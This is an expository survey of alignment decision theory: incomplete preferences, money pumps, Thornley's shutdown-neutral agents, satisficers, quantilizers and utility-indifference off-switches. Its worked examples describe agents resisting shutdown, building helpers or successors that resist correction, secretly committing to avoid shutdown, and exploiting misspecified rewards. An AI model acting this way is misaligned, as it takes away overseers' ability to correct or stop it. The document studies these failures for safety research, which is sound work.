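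This description covers what the agent prefers, but not what it does when the functions disagree. It might keep what it already has, pick at random, or let its earlier choices decide. This further rule largely determines whether gaps in its preferences make the agent exploitable and whether it would want to get rid of them.

### The money pump and the rule that blocks it

Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a scratch on it A−. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept, since it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the scratched egg, although it could have kept the unscratched one by refusing to trade.

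Ruth Chang suggested this money pump, and Gustafsson discusses it in the book that also contains his pump for independence. It is weaker than the pump against circular preferences because the agent's preferences never require it to trade. Thornley proposes a simple rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent has given up the perfect egg, so it refuses the scratched one and keeps the album.

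The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent choose against its preferences, but Thornley shows that it never does, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if it forbids B for being worse than A, and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, so it would have kept A.

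Gustafsson also offers a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel the losing choice at every step. This pump assumes that the agent chooses node by node. Thornley replies that an advanced machine may not choose this way, even if reason requires it. An agent that remembers the egg behaves differently from one that doesn't, so the succession theorem doesn't cover it either.

The original rule needed two repairs. One of them followed a reader's counterexample, in which an agent turns down a certain prize for a better gamble, loses the gamble, and is then offered a slightly worse version of the prize. Accepting would clearly be sensible, but the original rule forbids it. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since it turned down the first option.

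The other repair deals with gains the agent might miss. Suppose it can swap its egg for an album, and then the album for an egg with a dollar attached. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers will never accept the album, so it will never get the egg with the dollar. Thornley's broader version, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent avoids a sequence if another available one is at least as good by every utility function in its set and better by at least one, and it chooses freely among the rest. It will therefore give up the plain egg, and then either keep the album or take the egg with the dollar.

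*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises this approach, starting from a rule in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and can't compare X with Z. The usual rule eliminates only Y, because the agent prefers nothing to X or Z. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, also eliminates Z, because the agent is indifferent between Z and an option it has already eliminated. These preferences aren't transitive, but Bradley argues that rationality requires only the weaker condition that no circle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

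Petersen applies Bradley's rule to plans and adds a way of breaking ties. The agent may choose any plan that is acceptable now, unless at an earlier point it was worse than another currently acceptable plan. Agents that follow this rule and know what choices lie ahead never suffer a sure loss or miss a sure gain, whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute.

The result still holds for naive agents when there are chance events, as long as the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agents plan to do afterwards. This condition excludes some cases involving predictors. Petersen proves the result for sophisticated agents without this condition.

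### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley used the rule against a much broader claim. Writers on AI safety had often referred to "coherence theorems". As Thornley read them, they meant theorems proving that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this.

| Theorem or argument | What it concerns | Why it doesn't prove the claim |
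|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Which preferences fit expected utility theory | Has no conclusion about dominated strategies |
| Cox's theorem | Which degrees of belief behave like probabilities | Has no conclusion about preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that lead to certain losses in betting | Constrain beliefs but not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

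Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with losses, but they aren't theorems, because they need assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Thornley argues that if the pump for completeness fails, these pumps can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must satisfy the other axioms either.

Several readers thought the title misleading, since the theorems clearly exist and have something to do with coherence. One added that hardly anyone believed an advanced AI system must maximise expected utility in every situation. Thornley replied that the claim disputed in the post is weaker: every agent that isn't an EU maximiser will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows the rule is a counterexample.

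Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. He argued that whenever the agent had no preference between two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley replied that the rule gives the agent a reason. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and suggested that Thornley's agent escapes domination only as a rock does, by not wanting anything. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can still have many strong preferences and pursue them effectively, unlike a rock, which is like an agent that is indifferent between all options.

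A more troubling objection was that the rule might make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Once the agent has chosen A over B, it must refuse anything worse than B if it could have A instead, and each further choice adds more constraints. Thornley accepted that the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete after a sufficiently wide variety of choices. But after one choice between A and B, the agent may still lack a preference between them, and it might never face enough choices to constrain its behaviour completely.

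Another reader argued that EU maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so anyone who searches for powerful agents without understanding them well will probably find something very close to one. Thornley thought this could well be right. He was arguing more against the idea that an agent that starts with incomplete preferences will later turn itself into an EU maximiser.

### Subagents that agree to trades in advance

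John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once thought that gaps in an agent's preferences could last. He modelled an agent with such gaps as a committee of expected utility maximisers, or subagents, each of which can veto any trade. The committee trades only if every member gains, so nobody can pump money out of it, but no single utility function describes its choices. Wentworth applied the model to financial markets, where traders with different aims together behave like such a committee.

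Wentworth changed his mind after an objection from Nate Soares. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a speaker called N expects sufficiently capable AI systems not to pass up free gains, and sees this as a reason for them to avoid preferences that depend on what they already have. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops the objection into an argument that a committee will agree to give up some of its vetoes.

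Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first would change their utilities by −1 and +3, and the second by +3 and −1. The member who stood to lose would veto either offer if it came alone. But before they know which offer will come, a policy of accepting either gives each member an expected 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = +1. Both would agree to that policy, which commits the committee to trades that its original preferences didn't favour.

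If the offers aren't equally likely, the members may have to accept some of them only part of the time. Suppose nine offers in ten are of the first kind. If the members accepted everything, the first member would lose 0.6 on average. If they instead accept a fifth of the first kind and all of the second, the first member gains 0.12 on average and the second gains 0.44. Wentworth and Lorell use a random contract like this in their general argument. Whenever a system prefers B to A and has gaps between C and both of them, it can randomly commit itself to some trades from A to C and some from C to B. With the right probabilities, it ends up with C as often as before, but with B more often and A less often. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with no such trio already fits a utility function, so only systems that fit one have nothing left to gain from these contracts.

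The argument doesn't imply that every committee can make such a deal. If the offers were worth (−3, +1) and (+1, −3), accepting both would leave each member worse off. The members also have to agree roughly on how likely the offers are, and both offers must be possible. Wentworth and Lorell note that bets between the members might help if they disagree. The members may also fail to agree on how to divide the gain. One reader pointed out that the argument works only if trades are repeated and reversible. For example, two people may each refuse to die so that the other can live, and no later trade can repay the one who dies.

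### What the trades do and don't settle

Thornley replied, in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post, that the loss comes from the veto rule and not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule compares whole policies from the start. The table gives the expected gain for each utility function when the two original offers are equally likely. The last column shows how much weight the first function would need for each policy to maximise a weighted average of the two.

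| Policy | First function | Second function | Weight on the first function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Accept only (−1, +3) | −0.5 | +1.5 | Below 1/4 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 | Between 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Accept only (+3, −1) | +1.5 | −0.5 | Above 3/4 |

The Caprice Rule excludes only the first policy, because a policy of accepting either offer is better by both functions. The agent may follow any of the other three, each of which some EU maximiser would choose. So the prospect of gains from trade does force the agent to act like an EU maximiser in this one choice of policy, but it doesn't determine which EU maximiser. Even if the agent agrees to accept either offer, the weight could be anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and the agent could still have a gap between taking and refusing a different offer worth (+1, −2).

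Thornley also thought it odd that Wentworth and Lorell's subagents think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. An agent that always thinks ahead can get the gains without changing its preferences, and one that never thinks ahead won't notice that it is missing them. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan for the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future trade as part of a lottery. If the album has an even chance of leading to an offer of the egg with a dollar, the agent can work out how likely it would be to accept and compare the resulting lottery with keeping the plain egg.

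Wentworth's most telling objection was that the Caprice Rule seems to complete the agent's preferences gradually. Such an agent has no reason to avoid completing them all at once. Thornley conceded that this remained a problem. By the successor test, an agent with incomplete preferences need not be reflectively stable. In the example above, a successor that weighted the two functions equally would accept either offer, and no policy does better on both functions. The agent therefore has no reason not to appoint an EU maximiser as its successor.

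It may even have a positive reason to do so. Suppose that, left unchanged, it would choose among the three permissible policies with equal probability. Its expected gain by each function would then be (−0.5 + 1 + 1.5)/3, or about 0.67. A successor that always accepted either offer would gain 1 by each function. The agent could get the same result by settling on that policy itself, so it needn't fill every gap in its preferences. But indecision can lower an agent's expected gain even when none of the policies it might settle on is dominated.

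Petersen calls the worry that repeated choices will fill the gaps in an agent's preferences "trammelling", and argues that in most cases they won't. For example, a mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it is carrying out the plan it chose from two permissible ones.

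If an agent with incomplete preferences discovers options it hadn't known about, its earlier choices can limit what it does next. Petersen proves that when the options divide into classes, with each option comparable to all the others in its class and to none outside it, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For some purposes, including predicting whether an AI system will let people switch it off, the system's behaviour is what matters, and it makes little difference that the system might have picked another plan. Petersen replied that Thornley's design for an AI that allows shutdown uses gaps in the agent's preferences for a different purpose, which is to make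 the agent unwilling to spend resources on changing when shutdown happens.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

That design responds to a problem with complete preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short life that ends in shutdown and a longer one. If the longer life gets slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the shorter life gets slightly better, the agent may try to bring shutdown about. An agent with a preferential gap between the two lives can still lack a preference after either one improves slightly. Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown.

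Such an agent can have almost any preferences between two lives of the same length, such as preferring the one with more paperclips. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. This is more extreme than the customer's lack of preference between pistachio and mint, since adding raisins to the mint would give the customer a preference.

One might expect the agent to toss a coin whenever it could resist shutdown. Thornley argues that it won't, because a competent agent never faces a straight choice between a short life and a long one. Whatever it does, it should give every possible length at least some probability. Its actions change only how likely each length is. The argument then has four steps:

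1. The agent has no preference between two lotteries that have no possible lengths in common. This follows from its preferences over trajectories, with three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet.
2. If an agent has no preference among several outcomes, it won't pay to make some of them more likely. A customer who lacks a preference among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin.
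3. It follows that the agent won't pay to change the probabilities of different lengths. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent always chooses it. Thornley calls this neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. For every length, then, some way of allowing shutdown is usually better than resisting.

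In Thornley's example, a paperclip-making agent can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting.

| Option | Paperclips in a one-step life | Paperclips in a two-step life | Probability of the two-step life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. The neutral agent allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, however long it ends up running.

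The second step is essential, and an agent that simply follows a set of utility functions doesn't satisfy it. Suppose one function adds 10 to the number of paperclips for a two-step life, and another subtracts 10. The first function scores resisting at 10.8 and allowing at 2.2, while the second scores them at −7.2 and 0.2. The two functions rank the options in opposite orders, so an agent that followed both would have a preferential gap between allowing shutdown and resisting it, and might resist. This helps to explain why Thornley and Wentworth reached different conclusions. Wentworth pictured two subagents, one that wants shutdown and one that doesn't, which have good reason to make deals with each other. Thornley's agent isn't made up of subagents like these, but this difference means that it violates independence.

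### How much of expected utility remains

Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful, because it leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 now or $3 one step later, but may not get a second step. The first option earns more if the agent gets only one step, and the second earns more if it gets two, so neutrality doesn't determine the choice.

Thornley therefore adds further conditions, including the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over lives of a single length. From these he derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up each option's expected utility for each possible length, without weighting by how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. Waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent waits. Designers can adjust the utility scale for each length, for example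 to make the agent act as if long lives were more likely than short ones.

The resulting agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. Its beliefs about shutdown can still be accurate, because its decision rule ignores the part about how its actions change the timing. It has no preference gaps between the options it faces in deployment, since these all involve the same possible lengths. So even this prominent alternative to expected utility theory keeps most of the theory. The gaps matter in training, where they produce an agent that ignores its effect on the timing of shutdown.

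An agent that ignores the timing of its shutdown can be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it survives to the next step. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely, but the agent steals because doing so earns it an extra dollar whether or not it survives. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and train it to care about not stealing.

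A neutral agent might still resist shutdown in some cases. It might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button just because that is the most convenient place. Or it might treat successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips in a long life if it resisted than if it didn't. Thornley expects the second kind of agent to resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

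Thornley proposes to produce the gaps by lowering an agent's reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, while preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Suppose training consists of two rounds, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each round, or 0.8 if it repeats the length from the round before. An agent that always chooses the long trajectory gets 1.8. One that tosses a coin repeats itself half the time and gets an average of 1.9. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't remember which length it chose last. Its best option is to choose at random, which by Thornley's definition means having no preference.

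Thornley and co-authors tested the method on simple reinforcement-learning agents and found that it worked well. This supports the claim that training can make agents choose randomly between lengths, at least in small environments. The argument about shutdown also needs the other conditions to hold for a much more capable agent acting in the world.

### Whether neutrality would survive self-modification

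Resolute choice protects Thornley's agent from money pumps that exploit the gaps in its preferences, so those pumps give it no reason to fill the gaps. Its violation of independence is a more serious threat. In a case Thornley adapts from earlier work by Soares and colleagues, the agent would build something less willing to accept shutdown than it is.

The agent makes $1 in each of its first two steps. A coin toss then determines whether it gets bad news or good news. If the news is bad, it will survive the third step but make nothing in it. If the news is good, it could make $3 in the third step, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good, reducing the chance of shutdown to 20%.

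The agent earns $2 in a life that ends before the third step, whether or not it builds the robot. In lives that include the third step, it earns an average of $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because a larger share of those lives then follow good news. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it costs nothing. Yet after hearing good news, the same agent wouldn't spend anything on resisting shutdown itself. Like the agents with Allais preferences, it wants to bind its later self. Wentworth expected the two subagents to make a deal of the same form, in which they make shutdown less likely where survival is valuable and accept it elsewhere.

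Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble in practice, mainly because commitments use up resources. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to $1 for the shorter life and about $2.33 for the longer one, and the agent doesn't build it. With equal scales for the two lengths, though, the stronger rule still favours building the robot at any price below about 42 cents. A software agent might need only a short program to bind its successor, so developers may have to deliberately make such commitments require more resources.

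Because the agent is neutral, it is also bad at hiding what it does. Given a choice between building the robot secretly for $1 and openly for 50 cents, it will build openly, even if that makes immediate shutdown 99% likely. People can then notice and step in. Where commitments are cheap and the cheapest method is secret, Thornley expects the agent mostly to commit itself to shutting down immediately after any news but the very best. This raises the average outcome of its longer lives by removing the disappointing ones, and leaves it little to gain from also resisting shutdown.

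He gives similar reasons for thinking that the agent won't rewrite its own preferences or build successors that lack its neutrality. The agent can easily copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. Making a capable successor that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which would take a lot of resources, be hard to control and be easy for people to detect. These are reasons to expect neutrality to last while changing it is difficult, but they don't make the agent reflectively stable. It has no objection to a successor that resists shutdown if building one takes few enough resources and serves the agent's goal for each length of life.

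## Satisficers and quantilizers

Suppose an EU maximiser gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the agent still prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to 0.999, so it can always find a use for more resources, as the wiki article *Mild optimization* points out. Designers might prefer an agent that paints one car and then stops.

One candidate is the satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than an easier-to-compute approximation to maximising, and studies a learning rule that illustrates the difference. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by the difference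 between its results and the target, which is negative when the results fall short. If several actions exceed the target by similar amounts, the learner settles on the one it has tried most. If they all fall short, the rule favours the one it has tried least, so a learner whose target is too high never stops exploring.

### Why a satisficer approves a maximiser

A satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9 can appoint one of three successors. A copy of itself would make 9.5 paperclips on average, a maximiser would make 5,000, and a faulty program would make 3. The satisficer rejects the faulty program and accepts either of the others, so it is reflectively consistent here but not stable.

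A maximiser offered the same successors would reject the satisficer, because it can't accept an expected utility of 9.5 when it could have 5,000. Stuart Armstrong explains this asymmetry in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). If a plan passes the satisficer's threshold, any plan with higher expected utility passes too, so a satisficer can always accept what a maximiser would choose.

Some people use "satisficer" for an agent that maximises the expected value of a capped utility, such as the number of paperclips up to 9. This agent is an EU maximiser, so it is as stable as other EU maximisers, but it behaves differently from an agent that accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it satisfies the threshold agent but is almost worthless to the capped one. Like the car painter,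 the capped agent will go to great lengths to make 9 paperclips slightly more certain.

### Ties and effort

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer, which is free to become a maximiser, is likely to do so. Instead of following a complicated plan to reach its threshold, it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its successor. The successor would do at least as well unless others penalised it for being a maximiser. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

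The argument relies on the satisficer preferring plans that take less effort, but effort isn't part of the threshold rule, so a plan that takes a year and a plan that takes a second both pass if they meet the threshold. When readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also satisfy it. His reply shows that the satisficer has no reason to refuse the change, but not that it wants to change.

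A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it breaks ties. A maximiser rarely finds two plans exactly equal, but a satisficer constantly finds several that are good enough. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, it may never consider rewriting itself, but if it takes the one with the shortest description, it may rewrite itself immediately. Designers could add a rule against creating maximisers, but Armstrong thought such a rule would be very hard to write. *Mild optimization* gives one reason: at many points in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked answer is as easy as taking a random good one, so optimisation can return without the agent creating anything that looks like a new agent.

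Sometimes a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. In one reader's example, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so the satisficer has to become a maximiser before the toss to reach its threshold. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* accordingly says that satisficers are not always even reflectively consistent.

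An updateless satisficer could choose the policy of refusing the first prize. Another reader noted that it would still differ from a maximiser when several policies met its threshold, because it would choose among them using its original tie-breaking rule.

### Adding an upper limit

A satisficer accepts the maximiser worth 5,000 because 5,000 is above its threshold, so one might also set a ceiling. Armstrong considered agents that want their expected utility to fall within a range, much like the agent that aims for 12. These agents don't generally become maximisers, but they can become stranger kinds of agent.

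Suppose such an agent wants an expected utility above 4 and below 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 4 and 11, and one of them, each equally likely, will be removed. If the 11 is removed, the agent can't get above 4, so it may as well take 0. Even if it then gets 5 in each of the other two cases, its expected utility before the removal is only 10/3. It can do better by committing in advance to circular preferences, choosing 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0. It is then equally likely to get 0, 4 or 11, so its expected utility is 5, which is within its target range.

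The ceiling doesn't exclude extreme plans either. An agent that wanted the expected number of paperclips to be between 9 and 10 could switch on the maximiser with a probability of 0.19% and otherwise do nothing, which would give an expected 9.5 paperclips.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits how strongly the agent selects among its actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer works as follows:

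1. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best fraction q, measured by base probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

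Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is in charge of a paperclip factory, and its base distribution comes from a manager's behaviour. The manager usually runs the factory as normal, sometimes buys a better machine, and one time in a thousand seizes the town's steel.

| Action | Paperclips | Harm | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as normal | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
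| Buy a better machine | 150 | 0 | 9.9% | 99% |
| Seize the town's steel | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The manager makes about 115 paperclips on average and does 1 unit of harm. The quantilizer makes about 249 and does 10 units. A maximiser would seize the steel every time and do 1,000 units of harm.

Harm can't rise by more than a factor of ten here because the quantilizer never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it was. In general, let γ(a) be the base probability of an action, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) its harm, which is never negative. Since Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action,

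the sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × the sum of γ(a)c(a).

The designers don't need to know what the harms are. If they want this guarantee for every possible kind of harm, they can't do better than a quantilizer. An agent that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution would break the bound if all the harm came from that action. The best an agent can do within this limit is to start with the actions that have the highest expected utility and make each 1/q times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

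### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers harm but not the good that ordinary actions do and the utility function doesn't count. Suppose 90% of a manager's actions each do 1 unit of this uncounted good and the other 10% each do 9 units of harm, so their effects average to zero. If the harmful actions make the most paperclips, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose only from them. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that the guarantee on overall performance weakens as the possible uncounted good grows, and disappears if that good is unbounded.

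Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a jointed robot earned reward for leaning forward when the aim was to travel forward without falling. In another, a pinball program could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers achieved the real aim better than ordinary reinforcement learners on all three tasks, because the learners exploited the stated reward. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the robot task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

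Recent papers disagree about whether limiting how hard an agent optimises is worth the lost performance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward will cause catastrophe unless an enormous amount of information went into specifying that reward. The same reward can improve on existing performance if a soft constraint keeps the agent close to a starting distribution of policies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects satisficers and quantilizers to lose too much performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning equally. If so, developers may replace a quantilizer with a maximiser before the quantilizer can turn itself into one.

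### The quantilizer's successor

MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid a problem with satisficers, which is that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice. It isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer rarely does anything that is very unlikely under its base distribution.

Suppose the factory's quantilizer has to choose which program will run the factory next year. An imitator of the manager would make 115 paperclips, a quantilizer 249, and a maximiser 10,000. A base distribution drawn from cautious factory staff might give 60% to the quantilizer, 39.99% to the imitator and 0.01% to the maximiser. The best tenth of that distribution consists of the maximiser's 0.01% and 9.99% from the quantilizer, so the agent chooses a quantilizer with a probability of 99.9%.

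If the base distribution comes from engineers who install a maximiser in one case out of ten, maximisers fill the whole of the best tenth, and the quantilizer is certain to appoint one. Harm is still only ten times the base level, as the bound requires, but the base level is now 100 units instead of 1. If the base distribution instead contains 1% quantilizers, 99% imitators and no maximisers, the agent appoints an imitator nine times out of ten, so its successor usually optimises less than it does.

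A quantilizer is therefore stable only relative to a base distribution, and designers may not get the one they want. A program trained to imitate people has to estimate the probability of choices that aren't in its data. If the data show 1,000 people choosing a successor and none building a maximiser, the program might still give the maximiser a probability of about 1 in 1,000, which the quantilizer would raise to 1 in 100. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies this weakness in agents that are penalised for departing from an imitator. An optimiser can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator has too little evidence to exclude. The paper's remedy combines a pessimistic imitator, which withholds probability from actions the person might never take, with an agent that can ask for help when too little probability remains. In a 2026 discussion published by Forethought,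 a researcher who had helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI called the training of quantilizers an open problem.

### Many decisions

Even the cautious staff's base distribution may not protect the factory for long. If the agent makes the same choice every day for 1,000 days, with a 0.1% chance of appointing a maximiser each time, the chance that it appoints one at some point is about 63%. If people chose directly from the base distribution, the chance would be about 9.5%. The agent's risk is still less than ten times theirs, because a single choice is enough to cause the harm.

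The bound fails when harm depends on a combination of choices. For example, a program might buy or sell one share each minute, with a fair coin as the base distribution, while another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and later runs the record as code. The coin would produce any particular sequence of 20 trades about once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the better trade every minute, so if the better trades happen to encode a dangerous program, it is certain to produce that program. Each decision only doubles the probability of the chosen trade, but over 20 decisions the probability of the whole sequence rises by a factor of about a million.

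The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete policies. This restores the original bound, but the factor of ten then applies to all the agent's decisions combined. Spread evenly over 1,000 decisions, it allows each choice to become only about 0.2% more likely than under the base distribution. *Mild optimization* raises a related worry, that a quantilizer may avoid good long-run results because they are improbable under that distribution.

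Alternatively, designers can assume that the harms of separate decisions add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) makes an assumption of this kind for tasks with many steps, where the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. It gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. The assumption would be false for the share-trading program.

### Randomising because the goal may be wrong

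A quantilizer that judged its own design by expected utility would stop randomising, because a mixture of actions never has higher expected utility than the best action in it. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* removes this reason to stop by giving the agent a set of possible utility functions and having it plan for the worst of them. The agent treats its stated utility function as a possibly corrupted copy of the true one, and assumes only that the average error, weighted by the base distribution, is small.

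Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the agent's estimates of their value are off by at most 1 on average. All the error could fall on a single action, which would then be worth 1,000 less than it seems. A maximiser might choose that action. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 100 would lose at most 1,000/100 = 10 on average. Becoming a maximiser would therefore be a mistake by the agent's own cautious standard.

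The post proves that such an agent never expects to gain by turning itself into one that optimises something else, provided it updates its set of utility functions correctly. Like the infra-Bayesian agent with Ellsberg's urn, the agent has to remember what it would have received after other observations. If one possible utility function would have done well in those other cases, the agent can neglect it in this one.

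A commenter objected that the assumption about average error hides most of the difficulty. If building maximisers makes up a tenth of the base distribution, an average error of 1 means that building one is overvalued by at most 10. In the factory, building one does 1,000 units of harm, so the assumption is false and the theorem gives no protection. The commenter suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and having the agent expect the worst beyond them.

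### Where an unstable agent ends up

*Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015) proposes asking what an unstable agent would become and whether the new agent would keep the features that made the original one attractive. Designers might then be able to build the stable version directly.

Satisficing does not reliably survive self-modification, because a satisficer can turn itself into almost any kind of agent. If pressing a button would meet its threshold, it could become an agent that presses the button and then maximises the number of staples, or one that presses the button and does nothing else. An agent that nearly maximises one utility function may also end up maximising a different one.

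The pressure on an agent to become an EU maximiser also depends on how many decisions it has ahead. An agent that will make only one choice is under no such pressure, while one that expects to make trillions of related choices is under a great deal. With unlimited memory, an agent could keep its odd preferences by checking each choice against its history, and with unlimited foresight, it could do so by choosing its whole policy at once. Real agents have neither. One that runs short of memory might compress its past choices into a utility function that fits them, and one that runs short of foresight might settle on a rough overall policy. According to the post, different limits should lead to different stable preferences, so we can't predict what an agent will become just from knowing that it is unstable.

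### Agents that don't mind being switched off

The same gap between consistency and stability appears in designs for an off-switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep its switch working, even if it can modify itself, but doesn't care whether people press it. The usual method is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) note that such methods need only simple changes to the reward, which designers could make without fully understanding the reward itself.

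The amount of compensation is hard to get right. Suppose an agent expects to make 80 paperclips if it takes a route past the switch, and 100 if it takes a route that avoids the switch. If people press the switch, the agent gets credit for the 80 it would otherwise have made. It would be indifferent to shutdown if it reached the switch, but it will take the other route because it expects more paperclips there. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies this flaw in a simple version of indifference, and adds that the agent might also turn itself into an agent without a switch. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is 100 here.

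The agent's helpers are still a problem. If a helper that people can stop would bring the total to 100 paperclips and one they can't stop would bring it to 101, the agent prefers the second, since its compensation also rises to 101. *Human Control* (2023) finds that indifferent agents may build helpers that resist correction, because the agents don't prepare for being told to shut down. In a comment on *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*, a design its author later disowned, a reader described most indifference designs as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Agents with these designs can approve successors like themselves, but they lose nothing by creating a helper that simply maximises the original goal.

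*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It makes shutdown behaviour part of the reward function and gives the agent a reason to protect that function, so that successors inherit the behaviour. It also argues that any likely advanced agent of this kind will avoid building helpers it can't stop. The result depends on several formal conditions, suitable physical safeguards, and an original reward that gives the agent no incentive to manipulate the shutdown button.

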